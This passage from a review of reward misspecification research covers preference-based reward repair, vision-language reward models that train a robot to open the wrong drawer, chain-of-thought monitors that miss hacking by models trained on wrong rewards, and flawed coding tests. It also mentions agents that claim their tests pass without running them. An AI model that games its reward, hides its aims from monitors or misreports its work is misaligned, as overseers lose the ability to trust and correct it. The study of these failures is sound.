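PBRR has to infer which moments were bad from a preference between whole runs, but a person could point to them directly. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method in which the user watches the agent's best runs at intervals during training, marks a stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with it. The explanation can be a feature of the scene, a series of actions or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

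The system makes 10,000 copies of each marked stretch, keeping what the explanation mentions and randomising the rest, much as DFA copies a demonstration with different fruit. A network learns from these to predict how often the user has marked a given kind of behaviour, and training subtracts a penalty:

new reward = written reward − λ × predicted number of marks

(The paper prints a plus sign but describes the term as a penalty.) If the user keeps marking the same behaviour, the penalty grows.

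In one test, a robot on a 5-by-5 grid earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for every step forward, but lost nothing for turning, so it learned to turn on the spot forever. ITERS corrected this with an average of 3 marked stretches of behavior. It needed an average of 4.34 to stop a shop from ordering stock too often, and 123.33 to stop a car from changing lanes too often.

These numbers are much smaller than PBRR's thousands of preferences, but they don't measure the same effort. ITERS showed ten runs at each of 50 checkpoints in the grid task, so a user would have watched up to 500 runs to mark 3 stretches. The faults were also simple enough to describe in one rule, which the simulated user already knew. Gajcin and colleagues tested each setting three times and chose the strength of the penalty, λ, by hand. When λ was too low, the fault persisted, and in the grid task, setting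 it too high also slowed learning.

ITERS depends on the user recognising bad behaviour. A car that sits on an on-ramp is easy to spot, but an insulin dose that is slightly too low for days may not be.

### Staying close to the reference policy

A designer can also leave the written reward unchanged and limit how far the policy departs from a trusted one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that this can work because people design rewards with ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable stand-in for commute time. The correlation breaks down when an agent does things that human drivers don't, such as parking on the ramp.

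Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when the written reward correlates with the desired one over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, but optimising it produces a policy that earns less desired reward than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues' later worst-case method starts from the same kind of correlation.

To prevent hacking, training maximises the written return minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Language-model training commonly bases this penalty on how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how much time the two policies spend in each state and taking each action. On the ramp, a car needs to brake unusually only once to end up stopped, and it may then spend the rest of the run somewhere that human drivers pass through in seconds, so the first penalty can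 be small while the second is large. In their experiments, which included traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, penalising differences in time spent led to more of the desired reward.

This approach requires no preferences, which is a big advantage over PBRR. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it depends on a good reference policy. If the reference policy is mediocre, a strict limit keeps the agent mediocre and a loose limit lets it block the ramp. In their tests, PBRR did better than the best limit they could find, even though they used the desired reward itself to choose that limit. However, they deliberately set up tasks without a good reference policy, so the result is only weak evidence of how the methods compare when one is available.

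### How small an error can ruin a reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hope that correcting a reward at a few points may be enough to restore good behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an error at a single point can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and has a small chance, ε, of leaving at each step. It then moves to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and then to the goal, where it receives a large reward, M, before returning to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or the intermediate one.

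With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because getting there is progress, the cycle appears to earn 101, or about 0.99 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The best policy for this reward stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the desired reward, the lowest that any policy can get.

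The error comes from confusing the reward of a state with its value, which includes everything the agent can expect to earn later. Marklund and colleagues describe a reward as conflating the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture:

(1 − β) × desired reward + β × value

They prove that for any fixed amount of mixing β, however small, the agent ends up stuck in the intermediate state if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect similar trouble wherever agents can seldom return to a rewarding state but can easily stay in a promising one, though the proof covers only the three-state example.

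Preferences can cause this confusion. Someone who watches a short clip that ends one step from the goal will probably like it, because they anticipate what comes next. The standard way of learning from clips adds up only the rewards within each clip, so the person's approval is credited to the states they saw. In the extreme case, where people compare single steps and their choices depend on value, Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With the numbers above, the intermediate state would get a reward about 97 higher than the common state, nearly as much as the goal. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent trained on a learned reward in the game Montezuma's Revenge, which stayed at the top of a ladder, apparently because players climb it on the way to a key.

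The two results are compatible. Many rewards may need only a small repair, but the size of an error doesn't indicate how much damage it does. An error of 2 in a state where the agent can stay for the whole run does far more damage than the same error in a state it passes through once.

PBRR could probably fix the three-state reward. A person comparing a run spent entirely in the intermediate state with one spent waiting in the common state would prefer the second, because the first loses 1 per step and the second earns nothing. The correction would lower the intermediate state's reward below zero, and the next policy would head for the goal, even though the reference policy had never reached it.

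Using whole runs reduces the confusion, because little future is left to anticipate, but doesn't rule it out. In the tomato task, the method that learned a reward from scratch used whole runs and still learned to reward standing on a tomato instead of watering it. After 1,800 preferences, its agent stayed at a single tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found no such behaviour with PBRR.

In the insulin task, each run was cut into three parts to save memory. The simulated users judged each part by the reward within it. A doctor would also consider the patient's condition at the end of each part, and PBRR would treat that judgement about the future as if it were about what happened during the part.

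## A robot rewarded for opening the wrong drawer

Writing a separate reward for each task, or repairing one with thousands of preferences, takes a lot of work. Some robotics researchers have instead trained general reward models, which score a run from its camera images and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer". One model can serve as the training reward for many tasks. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues), a preprint from October 2026, found that training on these scores can make a robot open the wrong drawer more often, even while it gets better at opening the right one.

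The reward model in their main experiments was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built from a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) and trained on more than a million recordings. For successful demonstrations, the target score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the recording. Failed runs have no such target scores, so the model also learned to pick the better of two runs.

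The developers foresaw that the model might ignore the instruction, so in part of the training they paired one task's instruction with a video of a different task and set the target score to 0. They criticised a rival model, RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), for often giving its top score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. In one test on a physical arm, training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% after training with RoboReward.

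### Both drawers open more often

Luo and colleagues simulated a cabinet with three drawers, the upper one already partly open. A run succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed run counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most of the remaining failures, the robot makes little progress with anything.

The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by refining it in steps. The policy had learned from demonstrations, without a reward model. In 512 test runs, it succeeded in 17.2% and failed by acting on the wrong object in 14.1%.

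The researchers then fine-tuned this policy five times against Robometer, with 5,040 practice runs each time. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight images of the run. For comparison, they did the same with a reward computed from how far the middle drawer had opened in the simulation.

| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
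|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so training on the completion signal had no clear effect on wrong-object failures. These failures increased in all five Robometer policies. With three more training runs for each reward, Robometer still produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the completion signal (p = .0002). The policy, cabinet and training method were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

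The published recipe in the third row uses Robometer's progress estimates and ends a run once Robometer's success estimate exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer runs, the success estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

The rise in success also overstates the improvement, because a run counts as a success if the middle drawer opens, even if the robot also pulls out the upper one. Over all eight Robometer training runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and about half of that came from runs in which the robot opened both drawers. With the completion signal, success rose by 14.5 points, of which 10.8 came from runs in which the robot didn't open the upper drawer.

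Luo and colleagues also found that the result held at every threshold from 5 to 50 mm, not just at 20 mm. Both groups of policies ended up about equally far from the initial policy, so the result wasn't due to training changing the Robometer policies more.

### On a physical robot

The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. They tested the initial policy and three policies from each reward, with 120 trials per condition.

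| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the robot was more likely to open only the wrong drawer than to complete its task. The gap of 14.2 points between the two rewards has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 25.0 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% could be due to chance. The physical trials are therefore good evidence that wrong-object failures increased, but weaker evidence that a rising success rate would hide them.

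### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before using a reward model, designers commonly check whether it scores successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's runs, which looks good.

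But for successes against wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was .539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC (all failures) = λ × AUROC (wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. The initial policy failed in 82.8% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, so λ = 14.1/82.8, or about 0.17. The AUROC for the other failures must then be:

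(0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539) / 0.83 ≈ 0.91

Robometer is very good at detecting when a robot has achieved nothing, which is the case in 83% of the failures. Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure higher than every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

Something similar happened with another initial policy, which earlier work had already trained against both reward models. Across all runs from this policy and its fine-tuned versions, the AUROC was .813 overall but .372 against wrong-object failures, which means Robometer usually scored runs that opened the wrong drawer higher than successful runs.

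How much the average hides the problem depends on how the robot usually fails. *InstructMove* (2026), a test of whether robots follow instructions, found that a widely used policy failed mostly by lifting the wrong object. In 15 of 18 failures, it picked up something that resembled the target, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of a yellow lemon. If a reward model had the same two AUROC values on failures like those, its overall AUROC would be only about .60, and a designer would probably notice the problem.

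Lee and colleagues had found that, in simulation, reward models that were more accurate on recordings outside their training set tended to produce more successful policies (r = .83). But neither average accuracy nor task success measures wrong-object failures separately, and those increased in the drawer task. RoboReward's larger version had the lowest average error of the 22 models in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, yet on the drawer task it gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score of .95.

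### What the score responds to

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer distinguishes the drawers by changing the instruction and scoring the same images again. With "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged .75 and runs that had opened the top drawer averaged .60. The score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward had the same problem.

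The mismatched instructions in training probably didn't prevent this because most of them were too easy. If a video shows a robot folding a towel and the instruction is to open a drawer, the model can reject the match without distinguishing one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

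Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had built such examples a few months earlier for a reward model called *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*. They edited recordings of successful runs so that the robot appeared to handle the wrong object, or so that a different object replaced the target. A moment when the original run was 80% complete gets a target of −0.8 in the edited version, so a robot that nearly finishes the wrong task gets close to the lowest possible score. A policy trained with this reward model succeeded in 71 of 80 physical insertion trials. This is promising, but the drawer results illustrate why a success rate alone can't show whether the wrong-object problem has been fixed.

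### Why success and failure grow together

The success rate rose in the drawer task, whereas a designer who suspects reward hacking would normally look for a falling one. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more obvious case, in which a vision-language model's reward kept rising during training but the simulated robot never assembled the nut.

The explanation comes from training with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, here the initial policy π₀:

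maximise over π: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different runs have changed. The number β, often called the temperature, sets how heavily changes count, and a lower β allows more optimisation. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

new probability of a run ∝ initial probability × e^(reward/β)

Training multiplies each run's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

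To see what this does, take the initial rates from the drawer task and assume a score of 0.6 for every success, 0.55 for every wrong-object failure and 0.2 for every other failure. At β = 0.5:

Success: 0.172 × e^1.2 ≈ 0.571

Wrong drawer: 0.141 × e^1.1 ≈ 0.424

Other failures: 0.687 × e^0.4 ≈ 1.025

Dividing by the total of 2.020 gives new shares of about 28%, 21% and 51%. Success has the higher score, but wrong-object failures also become more common because both gain probability from the large group of runs that score 0.2.

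When β is high, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. In this example the overall average is 0.32, and the scores of 0.6 and 0.55 are both well above it. Robometer's actual averages on the initial policy's runs were similar, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with their users' mistakes.

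Lower temperatures can change the result. The table continues the example, then swaps the scores, giving the wrong drawer 0.6 and success 0.55.

| β | Success scores higher: success / wrong drawer | Wrong drawer scores higher: success / wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% / 14% | 17% / 14% |
| 0.5 | 28% / 21% | 26% / 23% |
| 0.1 | 64% / 32% | 40% / 55% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

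At β = 0.5 the two columns are almost the same, so a designer who optimises this weakly couldn't tell from the success rate which of the two policies they have. With stronger optimisation, one policy nearly always does the task and the other nearly always opens the wrong drawer.

Like the +5 reward for pits in Jueng's grid, the scores in the middle column count as correctly specified but can teach a partly trained policy the wrong behavior. The best policy for these scores opens the middle drawer every time, but stopping training at β = 0.5 or 0.1 leaves more wrong-object failures than there were at the start. Robometer's real scores vary from run to run, so the best policy for them is harder to predict. Of the 16 highest-scoring runs by the policy with earlier reward-model training and its descendants, 13 were wrong-object failures.

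### How well the formula fits

Comparing the same test runs before and after training supports this explanation. For the policy that had earlier reward-model training, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes, so hardly any of the increase in wrong-object failures came at the expense of successes.

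Luo and colleagues also used the formula to calculate how much each outcome should change, setting β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer, starting from the policy without earlier reward-model training, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. The formula was less accurate for a reward from a small classifier that the researchers had trained to recognise successes, predicting a 33-point rise in success when the actual rise was 16. The formula can only shift probability among things the initial policy already does, while real training also creates new behaviour. The main experiments also limited the size of each update instead of using the penalty in the formula.

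Predictions match results more closely in a simpler form of training, which leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and trains only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns for it to start from. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training method, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89. In two of the drawer experiments, training settled on the highest-scoring patterns. In one of these, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 runs and successes fell from 12 to 4, similar to the figures in the right-hand column of the table.

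Only 11 of the 29 such combinations showed a clear increase in wrong-object failures. Training on a visual reward therefore does not always cause the problem, and it would be useful to predict when it will.

### A check before training

The averages in the rule come from the initial policy's runs, so a designer can compute them before any fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues propose running the initial policy a few hundred times, labelling each run's outcome and scoring the run with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they would replace, training will probably make them more common. This check took 120 to 512 runs in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single round of fine-tuning. If there is no simulator to label the outcomes, a person could label them by watching the videos.

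It isn't always obvious which runs a wrong-object failure would replace. In the drawer task, it can replace any run, so its score should be compared with the overall average. In the other task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of which cube was there. Stacking the decoy would therefore replace stacking the target, so the scores for those two outcomes should be compared.

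Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position. This led to different predictions depending on where the cubes lay:

| Placement | Average score, target stacked | Average score, decoy stacked | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, similar red decoy second | .55 | .67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, similar red decoy first | .73 | .52 | No | 18% → 0% |
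| Target first, decoy sometimes red and sometimes blue | .67 | about .45 | No | 18% → 0% |

The researchers made all three predictions before training. The top two rows have the same task and reward model and differ only in the positions of the cubes, yet one policy learned to stack the wrong cube and the other stopped doing so altogether. In the third row, mixing in blue decoys was enough to reverse the outcome because they scored very low.

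The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, including tests of a repaired reward, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions in advance. But the studies used only two tasks and three initial policies. The check would also have flagged all three placements in the table, two of them wrongly, if the researchers had compared decoy stacks with the average of all runs, as they did in the drawer task. Anyone applying the check to a new task first has to work out how the policy makes its choices.

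### What the check can miss

The check works only if someone has thought to define the wrong outcome. Suppose the researchers had labelled each drawer run as just a success or a failure. Failures scored about .25 on average, below the overall .32, so the researchers would have predicted from the check that failures would become less common. Failures did fall, from about 83% of runs to 73%, but wrong-object failures increased. Watching the highest-scoring failures would probably have revealed the problem, but a person would still have had to recognise what those failures had in common.

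The outcome also has to occur in the initial runs. If the robot opens the wrong drawer once in a hundred runs, there is a 30% chance that 120 runs will contain no example of it. Behaviour that emerges only during training can't appear in the initial runs. One example is stopping cars on the on-ramp, which larger networks learned to do.

Averages can also mislead when optimisation is strong. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare cases with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change. In the constructed example, suppose that 95% of wrong-object failures score 0.2 and the other 5% score 1.0. Their average is 0.24, below the overall average of 0.27, so the check finds no problem. At β = 0.5 the failures' share does fall slightly, from 14.1% to 13.6%, but at β = 0.1 it rises to 68%, almost entirely because of the runs that score 1.0.

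### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, training more gently only slows the problem. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The classifier mentioned earlier worked as a reward, raising success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, it needed 384 labelled runs of this one task, and combining it with Robometer was no better than using it alone.

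The main repair needs no labels. After a simulated run ends, the system revisits the eight moments that Robometer scores. At each one, it returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer instead of the middle one, every new image shows the upper drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed, so the run no longer looks like progress.

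This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the initial policy's runs from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's completion signal. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the three repaired policies succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies but had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

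The improvement comes from moving the objects back. When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, failed because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer runs had nudged another drawer. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25.

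In two of the three training runs for the stacking version of the control without the reset, successes fell from 24 to 1 out of 128 runs. Anyone monitoring success would have noticed the drop, so progress doesn't always mask wrong-object failures as it did in the drawer task.

### Where the repair would not help

The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit any moment of a run. The repair can help train a policy in simulation for later use on a physical robot, as it did here, but it can't correct the reward when training takes place on the robot.

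Someone also has to tell the simulator which objects the instruction names. That is easy for "open the middle drawer", but "clear the table" names none of the objects the robot should move. Putting them all back would erase the robot's work and leave nothing to reward. A similar problem could arise if the robot has to move a box before it can open a drawer, because the new images would show the drawer passing through the box.

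When a robot makes a mistake with the object named in its instruction, the mistake stays visible in the images. If it is told to put a cup on the top shelf and puts it on the bottom one, the images show the cup in the wrong place, and the reward model has to detect the error. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods for scoring robots in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They say that a model that judges success can reject a wrong object or destination only if its training included such failures or its judgement is tied to the instruction.

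The repair can also hide harm that the original images would have shown. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the middle drawer, the system stands the vase up again before Robometer scores the run. The robot gets the same reward as if it had never touched the vase, so it has no incentive to be more careful.

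## Language models trained on the wrong grader

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives something like an account of what they were trying to do. Developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a monitor detects when a model has learned from the wrong reward.

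They set three tasks, each with a right reward and a wrong one:

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Right reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Write at most N words | 1 for staying within the limit | 1 for exceeding it |
| Judging | Judge two answers fairly | Highest for scoring them 50/50 | Highest for giving 90% to the answer from Gemini |
| Coding | Write code that passes all tests | 1 for passing all ten tests | 1 for passing at least one test but not all |

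In the judging task, one answer came from a Gemini model and the other from a Claude model. Human raters had liked both equally. The word limits were generous and ranged from 909 to 1,472 words, depending on the model.

Yan and Hewitt trained three models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano) on each reward, with three runs per combination. The prompts were the same for both rewards, so any difference in behaviour comes from the reward. Many earlier tests planted a hint in the prompt, so a monitor could succeed just by spotting that hint in the chain of thought.

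By the end of training, the models trained on the wrong reward hacked in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on the right reward. All the control models' hacks came from the coding task, where an honest attempt that fails a few tests also counts as a hack.

Two of the wrong rewards are extreme because they contradict the instruction. The coding reward is meant to simulate incomplete tests, but incomplete tests normally reward correct code as well as some faulty code, so a model can keep writing correct code without losing reward. Under this coding reward, correct code earns nothing, so the model has to learn to write bugs.

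### What the monitor missed

The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the chain of thought but not the answer, and it flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs. In the length task, the model could reason mostly about staying within the limit and then write an answer three times that long. In the judging task, the chains of thought rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini. In some coding runs, the model drafted its faulty solution in the chain of thought, where the monitor could check it. In others, the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

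Counting the words in each answer would have caught every length hack. The experiment is informative about tasks where answers are harder to check and the reasoning is the main evidence.

Yan and Hewitt report two monitorability scores. The reward-intent score measures whether the monitor can tell which reward a model trained on:

score = share of the wrongly rewarded model's outputs that the monitor flags × share of the control model's outputs that it doesn't flag

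A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. A monitor that flagged outputs by coin toss would score 0.25, and the average score in the experiment was 0.17.

The intervention score measures whether the monitor flags the outputs that hack. It penalises flags on a wrongly rewarded model's harmless outputs, and it adjusts for hacks that would have happened without the wrong reward. For example, gpt-oss-20b hacked in 67% of coding outputs and its control in 15%, so (67 − 15)/67, or 78%, of its hacks are due to the wrong reward. A monitor that flags 78% of the hacks therefore gets the maximum on the part of the score for catching hacks. The average intervention score was 0.13.

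A monitor that flags every output from the wrongly rewarded model and none from the control gets a reward-intent score of 1. But its intervention score is 0 if any of the flagged outputs was harmless, because it flagged all the harmless ones too. In the length task, where almost every output was a hack, the intervention score can therefore depend on very few outputs. Nemotron's average there was 0.08 with a spread of 0.11, which is what three runs scoring 0, 0 and 0.24 would give. If those were the scores, the zeros may have resulted from only one or two harmless outputs.

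A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, had an average reward-intent score of 0.05. The stronger monitor did better on length and coding but not on judging, where the chains of thought contained almost nothing for it to detect.

### Why the reasoning can stay on topic

The reward depends only on the answer, but training adjusts the whole output, including the chain of thought. For each prompt, the model writes eight outputs. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. Training makes every word of an output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

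As an invented example, suppose three of the eight answers exceed the word limit and earn 1. The average is 0.375, so those three have an advantage of 0.625 and the other five have −0.375. Suppose also that all eight chains of thought open with "I must stay under 909 words". The total push on that sentence is:

3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0

Suppose a grader rewards long answers. Training will not change how often the model writes a sentence in its chain of thought if that sentence appears equally often before long and short answers. If chains of thought that list many topics tend to precede long answers, such lists will become more common. A sentence like "the grader wants a long answer" could also become more common, but only if the model sometimes wrote it already, and the prompt gives it no reason to.

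In another experiment that fits this account, Yan and Hewitt gave the wrongly rewarded models' chains of thought to the untrained models, which then wrote the answers. In the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. The reasoning therefore led to long answers, mostly because it listed many topics, even though it contained no explicit aim to write at length.

A low monitorability score doesn't show that a model was hiding anything. The model may have learned to list too many topics without representing anywhere that the reward favours length, or it may have such a representation and never mention it. Yan and Hewitt didn't examine the networks' internal activity, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating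 information in its chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the model. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to misspecified rewards.

### Leaving the limit out of the prompt

The fruit robot's training reward was narrower than what the user meant by "get the fruit", but didn't contradict it. To test a more similar case, Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without stating the word limit in the prompt.

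The models still learned to exceed the unstated limit in 89% of outputs on average. The reward-intent score fell from 0.32 to 0.23, so monitoring can fail even without a direct contradiction. But the score for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.34 to 0.51 because that model listed even more topics, which the monitor treated as a sign of a long answer. This was the only task that could be tested this way, since a request for code already implies correct code.

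### Describing the reward to the model

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, doesn't require anyone to know the right reward. During the original training, the developer stores the model's answers to 50 set-aside prompts, along with their rewards. Another language model then reads the answers to the five prompts where rewards varied most and writes eight candidate descriptions of what earns a high reward. The developer tries each description in the untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that raises the model's reward most. One description chosen this way was "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit."

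The developer then trains the original model again on the same reward. For each prompt, the model generates half of its outputs with the description included. The updates treat these outputs as if the description had not been there, so the model learns to raise the reward without it.

Using the description for only half the outputs avoids the cancellation in the example above. In early experiments with the description in every prompt, nearly all the chains of thought mentioned it, whether they earned a high or a low reward, so training did not encourage the mentions.

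After the second round of training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The intervention score rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the reward-intent score from 0.17 to 0.59. In the coding task, a chain of thought might now include "We need to produce buggy solution". The second round taught the model to write such things, so that sentence isn't evidence that the earlier model knew what it was doing.

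The average hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of the drop came from gpt-oss-120b in the length task, where the rate fell from 100% to 45%. Without that case, the average fell from 85% to about 83.5%. Hacking increased by 7 points in two of the nine combinations of model and task. The method makes hacking easier to see, but it is unsurprising that hacking persists, because the model is still training on the wrong reward.

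It also caused more false alarms about the control models, especially in the judging task, where gpt-oss-20b had a reward-intent score of only 0.22. If the monitor flagged 85% of the wrongly rewarded model's outputs, it must have flagged about three-quarters of the control's.

Yan and Hewitt count these flags as errors, but they may be correct. People had rated the two answers in every training pair as equally good, so a model that judges fairly and one that always answers 50/50 would earn the same reward. According to one inferred description, this "right" reward favours a tie regardless of quality, which is accurate. A model that learned to do this would serve users badly whenever one answer was better.

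The description may be more useful than the second round of training, because a developer who reads that the reward favours answers over the limit can correct the grader. But some descriptions are wrong. The right coding reward only ran ten tests, yet according to one description it favoured code resembling a reference solution and might reject valid alternatives. A developer would have looked for a flaw that wasn't there, although other coding tests do have it.

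### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests used to check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the description.

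In one of these tasks, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code ignores type hints, and the description asks for it to read them. The programmer who originally fixed this wrote a function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, so they reject a working fix that uses any other name, even though whoever reported the problem presumably wanted any fix that worked.

Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behavior the task description didn't ask for. In one, the original fix addressed three problems and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

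These figures overstate how common the flaws are, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed. Still, 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) were flawed, which is 16% of the whole set. Strict tests also reward memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't ask for.

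OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because their descriptions are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

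Both sets are evaluations, not training rewards. A flawed test in an evaluation misjudges a model but doesn't teach it anything.

### When the tests are the reward

Some coding datasets use hidden tests to grade a model's fixes during training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) studies one of them, SWE-Gym, where a fix earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. If every reasonable fix fails the tests, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. If only some reasonable fixes fail, training favours the ones that match details missing from the task description.

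Suppose a model training on the diagram task wrote eight working fixes, and only one used the name `get_annotation`. That fix would have an advantage of 0.875 and the other seven −0.125 each, so training would make seven working fixes less likely because they didn't use that name.

Tests can also be too lenient. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public datasets for training coding models, where the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes wrong solutions that pass by accident from those that pass because the agent exploits a leak, for example by finding the original fix on the internet.

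Rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to make unnecessary edits, even when the tests are sound. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes training a small model to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing the tests. The average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. When given 200 programs without bugs, the model left 30.8% unchanged at the start of training and 20.5% at the end.

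The training tasks contained no correct programs, so the model never lost reward for altering one. Adding some would discourage edits that break working code, but not needless edits that keep it working, because those don't change the reward.

### Adding a judge to the tests

In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed the reward for agents that carry out tasks by typing terminal commands. Such an agent may claim that its tests pass without having run them. If its work happens to be correct, it earns the full reward, and training reinforces that claim along with the good work.

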